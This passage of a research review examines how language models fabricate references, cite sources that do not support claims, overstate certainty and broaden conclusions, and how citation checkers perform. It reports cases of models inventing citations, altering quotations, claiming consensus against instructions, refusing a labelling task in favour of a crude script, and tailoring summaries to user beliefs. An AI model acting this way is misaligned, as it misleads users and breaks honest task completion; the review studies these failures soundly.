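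The program judged 50.29% of the 331,809 references it could extract to be invalid. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references from each group by hand. All 400 that the program had judged valid were real, and 392 of the 400 it had judged invalid were invalid. The other eight were mostly web sources or works that the databases index poorly.

These verdicts seem reliable, but the task encouraged models to invent references. The prompt required an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, so a model that could name only six suitable papers had to make up at least four more. In CLINB, where the models chose how many sources to cite, they invented 10% to 25% of their links.

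The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's small Hunyuan model. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 22% of its references, GPT-5 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%. The share also varied by field, from 29% for research on language processing to 80% for digital libraries. Of the references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, probably because the models had seen little or nothing from 2025 in training.

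Xu and colleagues ran half of the prompts with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. With these settings, the average rate of invented references rose slightly, from 53% to 55%, and GPT-5's rose from 43% to 59%. This is weak evidence about search because they used the models through another company's service, and they acknowledge that its settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

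Familiarity with a topic also seems to matter outside computer science. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health and invented 35 of its 176 references. It invented one of the 35 references in a general review of depression, but 11 of the 24 in a specialised review of binge eating disorder.

### What reaches published papers

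Xu and colleagues ran the same program on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 of their 2.2 million references, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. Only 739 (29%) were invalid. The assistants could not trace 603 of these, and the other 136 had incorrect details, such as the title.

The program was right about 98% of the references it rejected in the models' lists but only 29% of those it rejected in published papers. It was no less accurate on the papers, but invalid references were much rarer there, at roughly one in 3,000 compared with about half in the models' lists. Although the program wrongly rejected fewer than one in 1,000 valid references in the papers, these still outnumbered the invalid ones.

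The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but people make such errors too. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a machine-learning paper called AugMix, and the mistake probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a peer-review website.

The true rates may be higher. Xu and colleagues rechecked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no errors, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.7%, which would be about 15,000 errors across 2.2 million references.

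Invented references are also becoming more common in biomedicine, though they are rarer there. *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million papers, found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 458 in 2025.

### How reliable are the checkers?

Testing a checker requires references known to be right or wrong. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built two sets of them for *CiteAudit*. The first has 3,586 correct references and 2,500 made by altering real ones, for example by replacing a technical term in the title, adding an author or changing the year. The second has 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from actual papers and scholarly records, which the team checked by hand.

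| Checker | Faulty caught, altered set | Faulty caught, real-world set | Correct ones flagged, altered set | Correct ones flagged, real-world set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| GPTZero (commercial tool) | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the altered references are realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in both sets. But GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled on the real-world set, and GPT-5.2 went from flagging no genuine references to flagging almost half. A checker can therefore accept every genuine reference in clean database records and still reject many from real papers, where references are often incomplete or oddly formatted.

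CiteAudit's system searches the web and scholarly databases before giving a verdict. Shi and colleagues noticed that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when instructed to, so some of these models' verdicts may have come from memory.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested newer models without search. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 15% of correct ones, while GPT-5.4 caught 77% and wrongly flagged 23%. If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions, Opus 4.7 would catch about 18 of them but also flag about 151 correct ones, so only about 11% of its flags would be right.

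Database access made some checkers wrongly flag more correct references. With database lookups, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of faulty references, up from 84%, but also flagged 48% of correct ones, up from 41%. It often rejected a reference because one database had no record of it, although no database is complete. Kim and colleagues built a two-stage system in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model. This system caught 99% of faulty references and wrongly flagged about 4% of correct ones. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

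False alarms are likely to be a problem for climate answers too, because these often cite reports by governments, companies and international bodies, which databases of research papers may not list. Recent papers can also cause false alarms. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of papers from 2024 and 2025, although Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no worse on these than on older papers.

The tools also differ in what they count as an invented reference. Citing a real paper with the wrong conference is an error, but a reader can still find the paper. Kim and colleagues found that which tool ranks first depends on whether such cases count as invented.

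### Real sources that do not support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the SourceCheckup system to test whether cited sources support a model's answers. It generates medical questions like those people post in online forums and collects the model's answers and sources. A language model then checks each statement in the answers against the sources.

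Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The share was similar in the climate test by Thulke and colleagues, where 28% of GPT-4o's claims lacked support, although they gave the model passages instead of having it find its own sources.

The answer-level figures are higher partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a whole answer. They don't mean that 50% to 90% of the medical advice was wrong.

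Doctors' independent assessments supported the results. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating medical errors*, which describes an earlier version of the study, the checking model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. That comparison slightly favors the model, because a consensus evens out individual doctors' mistakes and is therefore easier to match than one doctor's judgment. Other verifiers might have produced different percentages, since verifiers often give different results for the same citations.

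### What search changes

Fan and colleagues tested models with and without search, checking both for invented references and for references that do not support the claim. For the research questions in the test, GPT-5-mini wrote questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them little-known. Each model answered a question and two follow-ups, with a citation for every factual claim.

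The judge, also GPT-5-mini, searched for each cited work and read parts of its full text where it could. It recorded a reference failure if the work did not exist or its citation details were wrong, and a content failure if the work did not support the claim. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and covers only claims that had a sound reference.

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Content failures where the reference was sound |
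|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6% | 52% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 39% | 84% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7% | 30% | 24% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models. It also reduced the problem of references that do not support the claim, by a lot for Opus 4.5 but much less for GPT-5.2. The common view therefore fits GPT-5.2 fairly well but is too pessimistic about Opus 4.5.

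Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because they choose different sources. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the links they found. If this explanation is right, a model can improve its score by citing sources that are easier to read, which may not be the sources a scientist would want.

The content figures are also less certain than the reference figures. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of reference verdicts but 88% of content verdicts. The questions were deliberately hard, so failure rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

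Even with search, reference failure rates of 6% to 7% are not negligible. If failures occurred independently, an answer with ten cited claims would have a roughly even chance of containing at least one. Rao and colleagues found similar rates of invented links for models with web access.

Other tests of search tools have found no invented references, at least in short lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found none in lists of up to ten references on heart disease. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after 11th place, and nine concerned a new and broad topic. A 2026 test of searches about Spanish plumes, a weather pattern that brings hot air to north-western Europe, also found no invented references in the answers it scored.

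The problem of invented references is therefore mostly solved for short lists on established topics, but less so when a user wants many references or asks about new research. These results may be out of date, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released in late 2025 and no one seems to have published comparable rates for the models of late 2026. In Fan and colleagues' test, newer models did better than older ones from the same family, so current rates of invention are probably lower.

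### Answering from a collection of papers

*Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScholar, a system that searches a fixed collection of 45 million open-access papers instead of the open web. OpenScholar finds relevant passages and writes an answer that cites them, so it has real papers to cite and little need to produce references from memory.

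Asai and colleagues report that GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts. They tested the systems on ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 expert-written questions. According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' about 50% to 70% of the time.

GPT-4o was answering from memory, so the comparison with it shows the value of retrieval, but not whether a paper collection is better than a good web search. Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the cited references support the claims, as ClimateGPT's low support rate showed.

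### Citing a passage instead of a document

A citation to a whole IPCC report can be correct and still be of little use, because the reader has to find the evidence somewhere in thousands of pages. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, instead had models follow every claim with the name of a document and an exact quotation from it. They compared three ways to do this:

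- *Prompting* simply instructs the model to quote word for word.
- *Constrained generation* limits the model's next word, while it is quoting, to words that continue a passage in the document.
- *Repair afterwards* lets the model write freely, then replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document.

The repair method measures similarity by dividing the number of words two passages share by the number of distinct words across both, and requires a score of at least 0.7. Suppose a source states that "rainfall has likely increased since 1950" and the model misquotes it as "rainfall has very likely increased since 1950". The passages share six of seven distinct words, for a score of 0.86, so the method restores the original wording. It does not correct the model's own claim, so if that also says "very likely", the reader sees an overstated claim beside a correct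 quotation and can at least notice the difference.

The table compares prompting with repair for two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. "Location" measures how well the quoted passages match those marked as the right evidence. "Similarity" measures how close the quotation is in meaning to the claim. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Qwen: location | Qwen: similarity | Gemma: location | Gemma: similarity |
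|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (ASQA) | 13 → 62 | 57 → 52 | 12 → 42 | 64 → 73 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 6 → 24 | 65 → 57 | 29 → 21 | 69 → 72 |
| 32 fields (ExpertQA) | 6 → 28 | 65 → 57 | 16 → 30 | 69 → 69 |

Yeginbergen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a model gets better at locating evidence, but the evidence matches the claim less well. Qwen followed this pattern on all three sets of questions. Gemma, however, improved on both measures for general questions, and for biomedical questions it got worse at locating evidence while the evidence matched the claim better.

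The similarity score is also a poor measure of support because a model that writes the claim and the quotation together tends to make them sound alike, as Yeginbergen and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-5.4 judged whether the quotations supported the claims, all three methods scored well and repair scored highest.

Citing passages did not make the models use all the evidence. On the biomedical questions, which came with five documents each, 82% of citations were to the first two. A climate assistant with the same bias could quote the top search results precisely and miss a qualification further down the list.

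### Sources that cannot be opened

A paywall rarely stops anyone from confirming that a paper exists, because the paper's title, authors and often its abstract are public. But it can make it impossible to check whether the paper supports a claim. An abstract may confirm the main finding, but not a regional estimate or a caveat from the body of the paper. In CLINB, the software could not access up to half of the sources, because of paywalls or for other reasons.

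A test's result can depend considerably on how it treats sources that the checker cannot read. Suppose a checker can read half of an answer's sources and finds that 30% of those do not support their claims. The true failure rate is then between 15%, if all the unread sources support their claims, and 65%, if none do. Leaving out the unread sources gives 30%, which is right only if they fail at the same rate as the others.

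Access problems can also exclude whole systems from a comparison. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with web search because their judge could not open the links it returned. OpenScholar avoids the problem by using only open-access papers, so readers can check its citations, but it may miss evidence available only to subscribers.

It can be impossible to determine whether an unpublished or internal document even exists. Xu and colleagues found a reference that appears in Google Scholar's citation records but in no journal or database, and suggest that it may point to a restricted paper. Quoting the passage helps only partly, because a reader without access can compare the quotation with the claim but cannot confirm that the quotation is in the source.

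## Misread papers and overstated certainty

An answer can cite real papers and quote them accurately but still misrepresent them. Such errors are hard to count, because a checker has to know the whole literature on a subject to notice what an answer has missed or misjudged. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) chose the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe, because its literature is small enough for a checker to know in full.

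Schultz and two other researchers reviewed this literature in 2025. They searched for the exact phrase "Spanish plume" and found 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Only 18 discuss the plume substantially, and the other 84 mention it in passing. Al Kalbani and colleagues withheld the review from the AI tools and used it as the answer key.

### Finding the articles

In July and August 2026, five tools used the same prompt to search for the articles. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The other three are chat assistants in a mode that runs many web searches before answering.

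| Tool | Model | Articles found (of 102) | Found with a library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | – |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web interface) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | – |

Together, the tools found 57 articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so the true total may be a little higher.

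The two coding agents did far better after Al Kalbani signed in to the University of Manchester's library. The login opened subscription journals and also got the agents past websites that had blocked them, so the test doesn't show how much each effect helped. Blocking alone can make a large difference. Articles from the American Meteorological Society are free to read a year after publication, but its website blocked Claude Code. Without the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which was not blocked, found eight.

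The results were also skewed towards recent work. In the main search, the five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A reader who saw only the answer would have no sign that older work was missing.

### Mistaking a mention for a discussion

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs on Gemini 3.5 and answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool filled in a table with one row per article. The columns included the role the Spanish plume plays in the article and a supporting quotation with its page number.

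| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles recognised (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions misclassified as substantial (of 84) | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Quotations that match word for word | 100 | 94 | 101 |

The perfect scores in the first row come partly from classifying too many articles as substantial. Codex classified 84 of the 102 articles that way, and a tool that picked 84 at random would have caught about 15 of the 18 that really were substantial. Claude Code's score means more because it picked only 52. But a program that classified every article as a passing mention would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Code and about 35% for the other two.

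The tools may have applied "substantial" more loosely than the three people who wrote the 2025 review. That can't fully explain the errors, because all three tools received the same prompt and Claude Code made only about half as many.

The tools also made opposite errors. According to the 2025 review, seven articles describe a prefrontal trough, a zone of low pressure ahead of a cold front. NotebookLM identified six of the seven but also reported a trough in 33 other articles. Codex identified only one and had no false alarms.

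Checking the quotations would not have revealed these errors. A genuine quotation about the Spanish plume can come from an article about the plume or from one that mentions it once, in a list of possible causes. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code passed an exact-match check, including those for the articles they had misclassified. NotebookLM dropped or changed words in seven of its quotations without marking the changes. Of its 94 accurate quotations, 52 were not on the page it gave.

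### Accurate summaries with little insight

Next, the three tools wrote a critical synthesis of the literature on ten themes, such as where the air in the plume comes from and what researchers disagree about. Two of the paper's co-authors, Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Schultz had led the 2025 review, while Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms, had not worked on it.

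| Tool | Truthfulness (Schultz) | Insight (Schultz) | Truthfulness (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every text higher for truthfulness than for insight, though Schultz rated Claude Code's almost equally on both. Schultz ranked Claude Code first, while Anderson-Frey slightly preferred Codex. They gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and Schultz's ratings were almost a point higher on average.

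Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles overall. Codex cited only 27 and missed five of the substantial ones. A long reference list can therefore be a sign that a tool has not separated the important papers from the rest.

The most obvious overstatement was about agreement among researchers. NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus" on one point, although the prompt had said not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. Schultz noted that all three tools used unusually strong language on this theme.

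Another error came from the literature. The original 1968 definition describes the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later articles describe the plume itself as warm and moist, and one of the syntheses repeated this. A verifier would accept the claim if given one of those later articles but reject it if given the 1968 paper. The claim fails the strict definition of faithfulness because one of the supplied sources contradicts it, but a checker that stops at the first supporting passage would miss the contradiction.

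Both direct quotations in NotebookLM's synthesis had errors. It attributed one to a 2024 article that does not contain it. The sentence comes from a referee's comment on the manuscript, which was not among the 102 files. NotebookLM may have reproduced it from its training data, although nobody traced how it got into the text.

### Did the prompt cause the lack of insight?

Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own prompt. They required a source and page for every claim, banned outside knowledge and told the tools to write "Not established by the provided sources" where evidence was missing. The prompt had many rules against unsupported statements but none that encouraged justified interpretation. It allowed the tools to label a statement as an inference from several articles but did not define that label.

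This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because they tried only one prompt. The section on future research is some evidence against it. Under the same rules, Codex and Claude Code inferred research gaps that no single article had named, such as the need to calculate where the air comes from across many events. Several of their suggestions were close to the 2025 review's own recommendations. NotebookLM only repeated gaps that authors had already pointed out. The prompt therefore left some room for interpretation, and the tools differed in how much they used it. The same strict rules did not prevent the claim of "absolute consensus".

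The study covered one topic, used two reviewers, and ran each tool once per task, so some differences between the tools may be due to chance. The models may also have seen the 2025 review in training, which would make the results too favourable. The counts of misclassified articles and altered quotations are the findings that depend least on the reviewers' taste.

### Recognising how sure the IPCC is

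The strong language about consensus led Schultz to ask whether a language model recognises degrees of certainty at all. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) had tested earlier models on a version of this question in *ClimateX*. They collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each followed by a confidence level in brackets. They removed the level from 300 sentences and asked models to guess it.

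GPT-4 did best, answering 47% correctly after seeing four solved examples. Three college-educated volunteers without climate expertise averaged 36%, little better than the 33% they would have scored by always answering "medium".

The table shows the average guesses of GPT-4 and the volunteers, with "low" counted as 0, "medium" as 1, "high" as 2 and "very high" as 3.

| IPCC confidence level | Correct score | GPT-4 | Volunteers |
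|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

Lacombe and colleagues correctly conclude that the models were overconfident about the statements with low and medium confidence. But GPT-4 also underrated the statements with very high confidence, and its average over all 300 statements was only 0.08 too high. One would expect this from a model that has trouble telling the levels apart and stays near the middle. Cohere's Command XL was overconfident in general, with an average about 0.7 too high. For a reader, GPT-4's errors at the lower end are still more worrying than those at the upper end, because it recognised only five of the 50 low-confidence statements, and these are the findings that most need a warning.

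Two years later, the same team repeated the test with newer models (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7% without search, hardly better than GPT-4 in 2023, and 89.3% with web search.

The paper attributes the jump to better access to evidence, but the model may simply have found the answers. The sentences come from public reports that print the confidence level right after each one, and the paper does not mention excluding these reports from the search. This is still good news for a climate assistant, because the IPCC passages it retrieves usually include the confidence level. But neither test measured whether a model keeps the confidence level when it writes its own answer.

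The 2025 paper also argues that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with more, and 41.7% with the maximum. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of five to six points, so these scores are weak evidence that longer reasoning is generally harmful.

OpenAI's o3 refused to label all 300 statements one by one and eventually wrote a short program to do it. The program looked for certain words, so a sentence with "very likely" got "high confidence" and one with "unlikely" got "low confidence". This confuses the IPCC's likelihood scale with its confidence scale, since scientists can be highly confident that something is unlikely. The program still labeled 40.7% of the statements correctly, more than the volunteers did.

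### Conclusions broader than the study

A summary can also overstate a finding by extending it to people, places or times that the study did not cover. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of change:

- A statement about a specific group becomes a statement about a whole category, as when "many patients" becomes "patients".
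- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported an experiment in which disinformation affected "participants' climate change beliefs". In ChatGPT-4's summary, disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". The summary replaced "participants" with "individuals" and the past tense with the present, which turned the result of one experiment into a general claim about people.

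The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one such broad conclusion. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
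| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test the idea. They recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. That is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

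They also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad conclusions, but this figure is an odds ratio. If 20% of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries contained one, which is less than three times the human share.

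The method counts a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader conclusion, although many readers would see only a difference in style. Other changes are clearly serious. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", with no mention of doses or duration.

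Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broader claims still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A claim can therefore become too broad without sounding more certain, and a check for missing hedges would not catch it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may broaden claims because they overrate the credibility of statements about whole categories.

### Rewrites that sound more certain

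Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave models single sentences that reported scientific findings and asked for a paraphrase or a newspaper version. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which.

Five models, including small versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, changed the certainty in 38% to 64% of paraphrases and 44% to 75% of news versions. Three raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56% of the news versions, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude model, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

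People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When 129 people compared some of the same pairs, their agreement (alpha) was only about 0.25. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human view better than a typical individual did, but many of the changes it detected may be too small for readers to notice. These changes are probably not just noise, because the model found a change in only 24% of news versions by human writers. Belem and colleagues caution that this comparison is rough, since the human writers had different information and aims.

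An explicit instruction to preserve certainty, combined with instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported, reduced the share of changed news versions from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average bias largely disappeared. None of these instructions made the problem worse, unlike the accuracy prompt in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee. The reason for this difference is unclear because the two studies used different models and measured different things.

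Belem and colleagues also tested whether models sound more certain about findings they already believe, and found no meaningful link. Conflict with memory, which explains some unfaithful answers, therefore does not seem to explain overstated certainty. Models may instead have learned the confident style of science journalism. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* project similarly reports that summaries often removed hedges and strengthened causal claims, and that models may describe the same paper differently depending on the user's beliefs.

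### How a claim check can miss a lost "likely"

Lacombe and colleagues reprint two findings from the IPCC's 2021 physical-science report that show how qualifiers can disappear without lowering an answer's score. The first is that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has a best estimate of 3°C, with "a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (high confidence)". The second, which has medium confidence, is that the planet last stayed at least 2.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900 more than three million years ago.

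Suppose an assistant retrieves both findings and answers: "Doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 2.5°C to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The planet last stayed at least 2.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900 over three million years ago."

| Claim in the answer | What is missing | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is 3°C. | Nothing | supported | supported |
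| The warming would be 2.5°C to 4°C. | "likely", "high confidence" | supported | unsupported |
| The planet was last this warm over three million years ago. | "medium confidence" | supported | supported |

A lenient verifier accepts all three claims because the numbers match, so the answer gets a support rate of 100%, the same as an answer that kept every qualifier.

A strict verifier should reject the second claim because the passage does not entail it. "Likely" leaves up to about a one-in-three chance that the warming will fall outside the range. The same report gives a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, so a reader who takes 4°C as the upper limit could underestimate the worst case by a degree.

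The third claim is harder to catch. A verifier has to take the passage as true, and the passage states that the planet was last this warm over three million years ago. "Medium confidence" describes the strength of the evidence for that statement, so even a strict verifier can reasonably accept the claim without that qualifier. The answer then meets the formal definition of faithfulness, but the reader doesn't learn that the evidence is less than conclusive.

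Making the verifier stricter would therefore solve only part of the problem. A separate check could compare how certain the answer and the passage sound, as Belem and colleagues did. It would have to use the original sentences, because splitting an answer into claims can remove the hedges.

Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that the amount a summary leaves out matters less than whether the reader can recover it. If an answer omits the IPCC's "medium confidence" but links to the exact sentence, a reader can find the qualifier in seconds.

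## Which measurements can be trusted

Thulke and colleagues twice compared the Ragas-style verifier they used for their ClimateGPT results with human labels. The verifier rejected about 91% of the items in one test and accepted about 91% in the other.

### One verifier, two opposite results

The first test used Climate-FEVER. Thulke and colleagues kept the 3,348 claim-sentence pairs on which all annotators agreed. They counted both "refutes" and "not enough information" as unsupported. The second test used the climate policy answers that experts had labelled for Juhasz and colleagues. An answer passed if the verifier found support for more than half of its claims.

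| | Climate-FEVER pairs | Policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 3,348 | 1,367 |
| Supported or faithful items accepted | 20.6% | 93.7% |
| Unsupported or unfaithful items rejected | 99.7% | 29.5% |
| Overall agreement with people | 67.1% | 86.7% |
| Agreement from always giving the commoner answer | 59% | 89% |

The last row follows from the others. If *f* is the share of policy answers that the experts labelled faithful, then

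0.937*f* + 0.295(1 − *f*) = 0.867, so *f* = 0.572/0.642 ≈ 0.89.

A program that always answered "faithful" would agree with the experts 89% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the verifier. The verifier caught about 44 of the roughly 149 answers that experts labelled unfaithful and flagged about 77 that they labelled faithful. Its kappa works out to about 0.25, which is poor for that level of agreement.

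Some of these apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as support. One Climate-FEVER claim is that global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction. The evidence sentence says that many species face extinction or relocation, most immediately in coral reefs, mountains and the Arctic. The annotators accepted this as support. The verifier did not, which is correct under a strict definition of faithfulness because the sentence never mentions polar bears.

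In the policy test, the 50% cut-off probably explains many of the missed answers. An answer with 20 claims passes even if nine of them have no support, while an expert who notices one of the nine may call the whole answer unfaithful. The labels are also doubtful, because Juhasz and colleagues themselves called them "too noisy" on faithfulness. When Thulke and colleagues looked at a few of the disagreements, they sided with the verifier more often than with the experts, but this is weak evidence because the check was small and they had chosen the verifier.

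Thulke and colleagues call the two tests inconclusive and ask for a more thorough human evaluation. This seems right because neither test used ClimateGPT's own answers, which leaves the verifier's error rate on those answers unknown.

### Five verifiers and one set of citations

Goo and colleagues measured how much the choice of verifier matters by running five verifiers on citations written by four open models from 2026. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. Part of that range comes from differences between the systems that wrote the citations, but the range was nearly as wide when three of the verifiers judged the same 300 sentences.

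They also tested all five verifiers on 208 labelled pairs from SciFact.

| Verifier | Recall on SciFact | Specificity on SciFact | Flagged among the 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore (small version) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 4% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Ragas | 0.30 | 0.96 | – |
| DeBERTa (entailment classifier) | 0.25 | 0.97 | 18% |

No verifier did well on both recall (the share of supported claims it accepted) and specificity (the share of unsupported claims it rejected). DeBERTa rejected three out of four claims that people considered supported. AttrScore accepted most of the supported claims but also accepted nearly half of the unsupported ones. These figures slightly overstate AttrScore's performance, because Goo and colleagues had chosen its prompt using the same 208 pairs. On 802 other pairs, its recall was 0.94 and its specificity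 was 0.48.

The three verifiers agreed well on which of the 300 citations were supported (0.90 to 0.96) but poorly on which to flag (0.27 to 0.30). The measure of agreement on flags is

2 × (citations that both flag) / (citations that A flags + citations that B flags).

The published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged five of the same citations, which gives 10/33, or 0.30. AttrScore and DeBERTa flagged nine of the same citations, which gives 18/66, or 0.27.

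These two scores are almost equal but have different causes. DeBERTa flagged four times as many citations as AttrScore, so their agreement could not have exceeded 26/66, or 0.39. Most of their disagreement comes from DeBERTa being stricter. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations, and their agreement could have reached 0.79, so they flagged largely different ones.

The evidence supports Goo and colleagues' conclusions that no single set of flags is trustworthy and that rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same verifier and procedure. But the verifiers may be closer in ability than their verdicts suggest. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa also give each pair a score, and on SciFact all three scored a supported pair above an unsupported one 87% to 90% of the time. They differ mainly in the score they require to accept a claim.

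### From the measured rate to the true rate

If a verifier's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct for them. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *s* the verifier's specificity and *r* its recall. The verifier flags a share *s* of the unsupported claims, as it should, and a share 1 − *r* of the supported ones by mistake. The measured unsupported rate is therefore

*m* = *u* × *s* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*).

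Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the verifier has a specificity of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9. It flags 160 of the 200 unsupported claims and 80 of the 800 supported ones. The measured rate is 24%, although the true rate is 20%. Solving the formula for *u* recovers the true rate:

*u* = (*m* + *r* − 1) / (*s* + *r* − 1) = (0.24 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.14/0.7 = 0.2.

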